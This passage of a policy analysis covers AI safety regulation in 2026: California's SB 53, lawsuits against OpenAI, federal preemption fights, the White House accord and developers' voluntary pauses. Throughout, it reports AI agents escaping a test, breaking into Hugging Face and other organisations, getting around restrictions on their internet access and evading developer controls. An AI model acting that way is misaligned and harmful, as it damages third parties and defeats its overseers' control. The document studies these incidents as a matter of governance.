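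About six weeks after the law took effect, The Midas Project, the group that noticed Anthropic's deleted pledges, accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

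OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it had no definitive way to measure this. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disputed. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The good-faith exception would not settle the matter, since it covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework.

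In September 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time over its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control. SB 53 requires summaries of such assessments by the day of release. This accusation should be easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depends on what a sentence in the framework means.

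### The Hugging Face attack and older laws

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the most serious incident of 2026, in which its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit such deception. According to a California Assembly analysis, one of the amendments that narrowed the bill limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

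California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under broader laws, for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the conduct SB 53 forbids. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the state's case.

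The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, which could cost far more than a fine under SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

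Days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups have to sue under another law.

Other states also used powers they already had. Fifteen of them demanded transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless third parties oversaw it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* in Tom's Hardware. Florida has no frontier law like California's, so counting only statutes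 understates the threat from the states.

California has much to lose if it drives developers away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total, and that half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers could reasonably have doubted that the state would sue either company. Its lawsuit against OpenAI should make them take later threats more seriously.

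### The attempts at federal override

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. In December the administration tried to override state AI laws without Congress, through Executive Order 14365 and its litigation task force.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). Illinois acted within seven months. The White House had more success in Utah, where its letter stopped a bill in February 2026. Republicans control Utah's legislature, while Democrats govern California, New York and Illinois, so the administration's pressure probably reduced the threat of regulation most in states where its allies were in power.

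State officials also resisted together. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. By October 2026, California Attorney General Bonta was claiming credit for opposing three federal attempts to prevent state regulation (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The month before, he had joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI developers.

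SB 53 leaves room for such a federal law. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a developer can meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that California has recognised as equivalent or stricter. Although California was resisting federal preemption of its own rules, SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

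In December 2025 the AI developer xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to reveal their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53, which the suit does not challenge, gives developers less reason to object on this ground because it lets them redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

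### Did state threats replace the federal one?

Any evidence that the prospect of state laws kept safety effort going after the federal retreat has to come from before each legal duty began. The table shows when state law made each kind of effort compulsory for large developers. European rules had already made some of it compulsory.

| Safety measure | Voluntary under state law until | First state to require it |
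|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and following it | End of 2025 | California |
| Publishing summaries of risk assessments with each new model | End of 2025 | California |
| Reporting critical safety incidents to the state | End of 2025 | California |
| Yearly independent audit | End of 2027 | Illinois |
| Assessment by an SB 813 verification organisation | Still voluntary | None |

For the first three measures, the useful period runs from January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, to the signing of SB 53 that September. For the rest of the year, developers were preparing for a law that had already passed. Anthropic and others kept publishing frameworks and system cards during the useful period, but the practice began in 2023, before California had a bill on the subject. SB 53 also required little change in the form of these documents, since a system card with the required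 information counts as the report on a new model.

State laws reach far enough to have mattered. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework" even without federal action. A developer would gain little by writing a separate safety framework for the other states.

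Anthropic's loosening of its promise to pause is evidence against the idea that state threats sustained voluntary safety effort. It loosened the promise in February 2026, when SB 53 was in force and New York had passed its own law. Neither law required a pause, and SB 53 would have let Anthropic drop the promise even from a framework it had to follow, as long as it published its reasons. OpenAI failed to contain its agents later, in the month Illinois enacted the strictest of the three laws. At most, the states sustained what companies published, and there is little sign that they sustained the more expensive work of containing dangerous models.

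Audits should eventually provide a better test, because no state requires them before 2028. Six companies promised the White House to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, a year before Illinois law would require them to. They may have been preparing for the Illinois law, but they made the promise to the federal government after months of alarming incidents, so the timing alone does not establish which government they were responding to.

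### Did companies accept mild laws to avoid strict ones?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became milder before they were final. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made risk assessments of internally used models confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the state Assembly's analysis.

New York's lawmakers cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. A developer's first violation can now cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The state also adopted California's revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until 2027. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency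 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's SB 53 was already law, so she had a milder model to copy. A developer that helped pass a modest law in California could therefore expect some relief in New York too.

Anthropic supported SB 53, but it is a weak example of a company accepting a mild law to avoid a strict one, because it had told Newsom in 2024 that the benefits of the stricter SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI is a better example because it opposed SB 1047 and later supported SB 53. In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin writes that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the earlier opposition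 to 2024, before SB 53 existed, and may be referring to SB 1047.

OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. It also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security controls. OpenAI said it was already strengthening its safeguards after the attack, so such duties might have added little to its costs. By then stricter rules looked more likely, and a company that proposes amendments has some influence over the content of the rules.

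According to Particle News, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315 in Illinois, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source developers. The companies' support is harder to explain as a bargain for mild rules, because the bill required a yearly audit, which neither California nor New York imposed. That explanation works only if the companies feared something stricter, and no stricter bill appears to have been close to passing in Illinois.

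California soon returned to stricter ideas after passing its milder law. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. But after the attack on Hugging Face, he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

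## The return of the federal threat in 2026

In early 2026 the White House was still working against AI safety rules. It helped stop Utah's bill in February, and on 20 March it proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress, as Broadband Breakfast recounts. Later that year, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems. By December Democrats were preparing to take over both chambers of Congress, and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors. The break-ins could have led developers to do more safety work even if nobody had proposed a law, so the order of events matters.

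| Date (2026) | Political events | Developers' acts |
|---|---|---|
| February–April | White House opposes Utah's safety bill and proposes a minimal national standard | Anthropic loosens its promise to pause, then withholds Mythos |
| May | White House reportedly considers clearing new models before release | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing |
| June | Executive order on voluntary reviews; draft House bill (4 June); export-control directive | Anthropic suspends access to its newest models, as ordered |
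| July | FRONTIER Act introduced (23 July) | OpenAI (21 July) and Anthropic (30 July) disclose break-ins by their models |
| August | FRONTIER Act waits in committee | OpenAI and Anthropic pause parts of their training |
| Mid-September | Trump rejects guardrails and a slowdown | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise to admit outside evaluators |
| Late September | | OpenAI pauses training again, then shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) |
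| 29–30 September | Trump signs the White House accord; official confirms FTC probe | Six companies sign the accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers | |
| 19 November | Rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand | |
| 30 November | | Anthropic announces a six-week training delay and moves staff to safety |
| 3 December | White House announces dates for the accord | Signatories agree to the dates |

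### Government testing in May

The Commerce Department announced in May that its testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements to fit the centre's new instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* points out that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration might require clearance of new models.

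These agreements fit the theory best of everything developers did voluntarily in 2026. Three more companies signed before anyone had disclosed the break-ins, so the break-ins cannot explain why they signed. Compulsory clearance would have given officials control over release dates, and a company that already let the government test its models could argue that clearance was unnecessary.

The companies can hardly have negotiated the agreements in a day, though they may have known what officials were considering before the press did. Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld in April because of its hacking ability, is another possible cause. It could have alarmed the government and the developers at the same time.

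Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that around the start of June Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. If the companies had hoped to avoid compulsory clearance, they got what they wanted, although it is unclear whether their agreements contributed. The export-control directive against Anthropic that month showed that the administration could restrict a model without a new law. Developers therefore had reason to cooperate with officials whatever they expected from Congress.

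### Two bills in the House

On 4 June Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could have cost a developer $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53.

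The draft made a federal safety law more plausible, because Obernolte leads the House Republicans' policy committee. Voters in both parties also wanted more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

But the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have faced a stricter federal law but fewer state ones, so the draft did not clearly increase the total threat. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it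 could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did not produce most of the bill's main ideas, which had already been public for seven weeks. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) confirms that the sponsors developed the bill as part of the June draft.

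The attack may still have helped the bill gain support. The bill started with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, and had eleven by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm also says the bill would let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he found an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state frontier law in force gives a regulator this power.

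LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. In mid-September, Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote on the combined package in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes him calling the process "frustratingly slow". A binding federal law was therefore possible in August and September, but not close.

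### The break-ins and the summer pauses

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates of four AI companies' disclosures. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown its model Claude breaking into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and it did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

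OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

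The break-ins explain these pauses better than the threat of a federal law. Each company acted within weeks of learning what its models had done, and Anthropic stopped the kind of test its models had escaped from. OpenAI resumed its largest run while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. If it had paused mainly to persuade Congress that no law was needed, it would have had reason to wait for the outcome. It more likely restarted because it thought its safeguards were ready.

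Developers also faced regulatory threats beyond federal law. Illinois enacted its frontier law that July, and the European Commission gained its powers over model developers in August. A developer could therefore have paused with regulators in mind even if it expected no federal regulation.

OpenAI paused work again in September, and by the 25th it had stopped training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got around restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both accounts describe the pause as a response to an incident.

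### An offer the president refused

In September 2026, Dario Amodei went beyond pausing particular kinds of work and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The speed of AI progress since about the start of the summer had partly persuaded him. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access and assess its safety practices.

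The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". So two leading developers had promised more voluntary effort while the president opposed both a slowdown and new rules, which would not be expected if voluntary effort depended only on the White House's attitude.

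The promise to admit evaluators required no government action, but the wider slowdown did, because Amodei wanted governments and industry to coordinate it. The other companies gave up little by supporting the slowdown while the president refused to take part.

The developers have also delivered less than they promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the commitment excellent but writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. He still considers the access they do allow an improvement.

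### The shelved model

OpenAI gave up more when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. No federal law required the halt, and none was close to passing. Evidence about the model explains the decision more directly than a bill that had not yet had a hearing.

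The timing makes a political motive possible, because OpenAI's president went to the White House the next day to sign an accord on AI safety. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, that inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may already have known that it was under scrutiny. The commission enforces existing law, and its inquiry did not by itself make new rules more likely. But it suggested that Washington was more willing to investigate AI companies than in July 2025, when the AI Action Plan tried to limit the commission's older cases.

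Incidents and the threat of regulation are also hard to separate because an incident strengthens the case for regulation. Another break-in would have harmed its victims and embarrassed OpenAI, but it would also have given legislators a better argument for a law. A company that fears regulation can therefore be expected to work harder to prevent incidents, especially just after one has alarmed the public. What looks like a response to an incident may also be an attempt to preempt regulation, and the dates alone cannot show how much each motive contributed.

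### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. Its official title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company would:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways;
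- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The outside auditors report to the company's own board, and the four commitments do not include publishing their findings. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

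The accord resembles the voluntary programmes Lyon and Maxwell described in 2000, which governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger. Here, much of the opposition came from the president who sponsored the accord. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a weak threat of legislation leads to an undemanding agreement. The six companies could sign without fearing that this administration would soon impose something harsher.

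The signatories may have had the next Congress in mind. They at least acknowledged that a law might follow, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They also wrote that they would carry out the controls whether or not anyone required them to, which would make regulation less necessary. Trump had his own reason to show voters that someone was dealing with the problem, because the midterm elections were five weeks away.

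The break-ins led directly to the accord's promise about unintended access to other systems. They also increased the political pressure that brought the president and the companies together. It is not possible to say whether the break-ins or the upcoming election alone would have led the companies to sign.

Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that a programme reduces public demand for a law most when the whole industry joins. The accord covered most of the leading American developers, but not Microsoft, whose models the government tests under the May agreements. It also did little to convince sceptics. AP quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, as arguing that only liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks.

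### What the elections changed

The elections of 3 November strengthened the federal threat more clearly than anything else that year. Democrats will control the committees from January, so they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas even if Trump vetoes their bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks.

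Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act followed on 19 November. It would let stricter state laws survive, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Developers would lose most of the relief from state laws that the earlier version offered. But Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and a bill without Republican support is less likely to survive a veto. The rewrite therefore made the proposed law more burdensome for developers and may have made it less likely to pass.

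Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Lieu plans to push for a law requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have. Neither proposal looks likely to become law under Trump, though both may make the FRONTIER Act seem moderate to a developer deciding what to oppose.

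The election is only a partial test of the theory, because a clean test would require the threat to change for reasons unrelated to AI. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The break-ins may have influenced some of these voters and so caused part of the new threat. Others were probably thinking about electricity bills, water or land, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. That part of the change had little to do with how safely developers trained their models.

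Companies could also see the change coming, because surveys earlier in the year had shown demand for regulation. They could prepare for a less friendly Congress before the votes were counted, so a step they took in October might have been a response to the November election.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, less than four weeks after the elections, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's actions as first steps towards following his proposed law, which would regulate the pace of development. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January.

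Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, monitoring and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that many of the first group came from the teams that train and run the models. The company also set up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

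The delay is a sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have started on time. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. The loosened policy that Anthropic adopted in February did not require it to delay if even one competitor without strong safeguards was close behind, so the company seems to have done more than it had promised.

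Anthropic's sacrifice was limited. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and that it continued smaller research projects during the delay. But it postponed the general release of some other advanced models that fell short of its standards. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the postponed launches "costly delays".

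The elections may have affected when Amodei announced the delay, or how long it was, more than whether there would be one. He announced it after the elections and Trahan's rewrite, when the threat of regulation was stronger. But Anthropic must have decided by the end of November not to start that month, and may have decided well before the vote. Amodei had also asked for slower progress in September, when Trump was rejecting the idea.

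An incident does not fully explain the delay either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei saying that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. If he is right, there was no new emergency, but the company could still have concluded from the summer's break-ins that its old standards were too low. More capable models are a third possible cause. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

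In the same essay, Amodei called for a law that could block the training of dangerous models, and he wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas. A company trying to prevent regulation would not normally ask for more of it, so this weakens the idea that the delay was meant to avert a law. The delay could still help Anthropic influence what the law contains.

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. Amodei proposed that a law, which would also bind Anthropic's rivals, should begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he proposed for the law, which fits the theory of free-riding well.

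### Dates for the accord

Three days after Anthropic's announcement, the White House met the accord's signatories and published a timetable, which CNA reported. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and are to announce by the same day how they will put the new controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

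The September accord had no such dates. The companies accepted them a month after the elections and a month before the new Congress, which is the order the theory predicts. The politics had changed more than the incidents had since September, so the stronger threat explains the timetable better than it explains the accord itself. The administration may have wanted the timetable as much as the companies did, since a working audit system would help Trump argue that Congress need not pass a law.

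Meeting the dates also requires less than it might seem to. A company can hire an auditor in December before the auditor has examined anything, and it can meet the January deadline with standards it wrote itself. The aim of holding a board review is weaker still. Outsiders can learn more from how much access the auditors get and from whether any developer delays a model because of an audit's findings.

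## Why developers asked for binding rules

On 30 November 2026, three days before the White House published the accord's timetable, Dario Amodei asked Congress for a law that could stop his own company from training a model. In the simplest theory of preemptive self-regulation, a firm makes voluntary efforts in order to avoid such a law. A developer that makes those efforts and also asks for the law must have a further motive.

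### The requests

Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June, before the summer's break-ins came to light. His 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", including a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. According to Coin Insider, outside auditors would test large models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

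OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators and urged governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by backing independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

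Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in the second part of his essay, on 30 November. The table draws on summaries in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release | Has begun to assess these risks |
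| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed third party; government may block release, training or internal use | Lets CAISI test its models |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly an employee's access | Admits evaluators, reportedly with less than full access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model helps build its successors | Is trying a 14-day wait |
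| Pacing | No training or use beyond set capability limits unless safeguards improve too | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improved. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It is therefore a request for common standards, which is much weaker than OpenAI's call in September for a national law.

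Other developers asked for less. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes Amodei's proposal as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The head of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's proposal in September, but Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Meta's chief executive was not among the September supporters. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

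### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) set out this argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose a law adds $2 to a market leader's cost of serving each customer and $5 to its rivals'. If the rivals raise their prices and the leader can therefore charge $3 more, it earns an extra $1 per customer. The leader gains overall unless the higher price drives away too many customers.

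Denicolò (2008) connects this argument to voluntary effort in *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance*. In his model, the government does not know how expensive a cleaner technology is. A firm that can adopt it cheaply does more than the law requires in order to bring about stricter rules, which would hurt its less efficient rivals more. The government infers from the firm's overcompliance that stricter rules would be affordable, and it tightens them. In Maxwell's model, by contrast, the low-cost firm hides its low costs to avoid strict rules.

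Anthropic's conduct resembles the signal Denicolò describes. Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures first steps towards following the law he proposes, and they show legislators that a developer can take such steps and stay in business. But Denicolò's explanation also requires that the rules hurt rivals more than Anthropic. Within days, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which suggests that at least this measure would give Anthropic little advantage over its closest competitor.

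### Rules that bind everyone

A law can also help every company it covers by assuring each that the others will bear the cost too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how this can work between a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer works on safety first, and the specialist can then add more. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two firms share, but each pays for its own safety work.

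A simple case of the *Backfiring Effect* model shows why both firms may want a rule. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, the firms split revenue equally, and adding *s* units of safety costs a firm *s*². These numbers are illustrative, and in the paper the firms bargain over the split.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
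|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Developer must add 2, final product must reach 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Final product must reach 1.8, no duty on developer | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

Without a rule, each firm stops at a safety effort of 1 because it pays the whole cost of further work but receives only half the revenue. If only the developer raised its effort to 2, its profit would fall from 3 to 2. When the law makes both firms do more, each makes a profit of 4, so both prefer to have the rule.

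The last row shows how a weak rule can make the product less safe. If the specialist must deliver safety of 1.8 whatever the developer does, the developer can stop working on safety and still collect its share. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.8, and the developer's profit rises to 3.6. A developer could therefore sincerely support a law that leaves the public worse off, as long as the law places its duties on the companies that use the developer's models.

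The two firms in this model are partners, so it is of little help in understanding rivals that could take each other's customers. Han and colleagues' model of an AI race fits that case better. A law binding both developers could remove their temptation to skip precautions.

OpenAI's stated reasons fit this explanation closely. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes its wish to avoid putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage". InfoCom reports that Amodei argued that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. He also wrote in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.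 He may have meant antitrust law, which stopped the drug companies from making a joint pledge in 1993.

An American law could not directly bind Chinese developers, so Amodei also wants to restrict their access to chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres. He asks for stronger measures against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model. These restrictions would make it harder for Chinese companies to overtake American ones that slowed down. They would also raise rivals' costs, so both explanations predict this request.

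### A milder law, or a single one

A company may support a law because it expects more costly rules without it. It should accept a mild law, by the logic of Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, if that law costs less than the company expects to lose from a strict one and ends the demand for the strict one. The same reasoning applies to a federal law that replaces several state laws that together cost more. In both cases, companies should ask for rules more often as the threat of stricter ones grows. They should also want a federal law to override state laws.

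The clearest example is a June 2026 blueprint, apparently from OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint's plan for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would copy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. Large developers would keep duties they already had or expected, but no state could add to them. The blueprint appeared in the same week as the House draft with a three-year override of state laws.

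Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also accepted federal override of state law but called for it to be "surgical". States would keep control of matters such as child safety, while the federal law would take over the specific safety functions it covered. By November Amodei wanted more room for the states. thezvi quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

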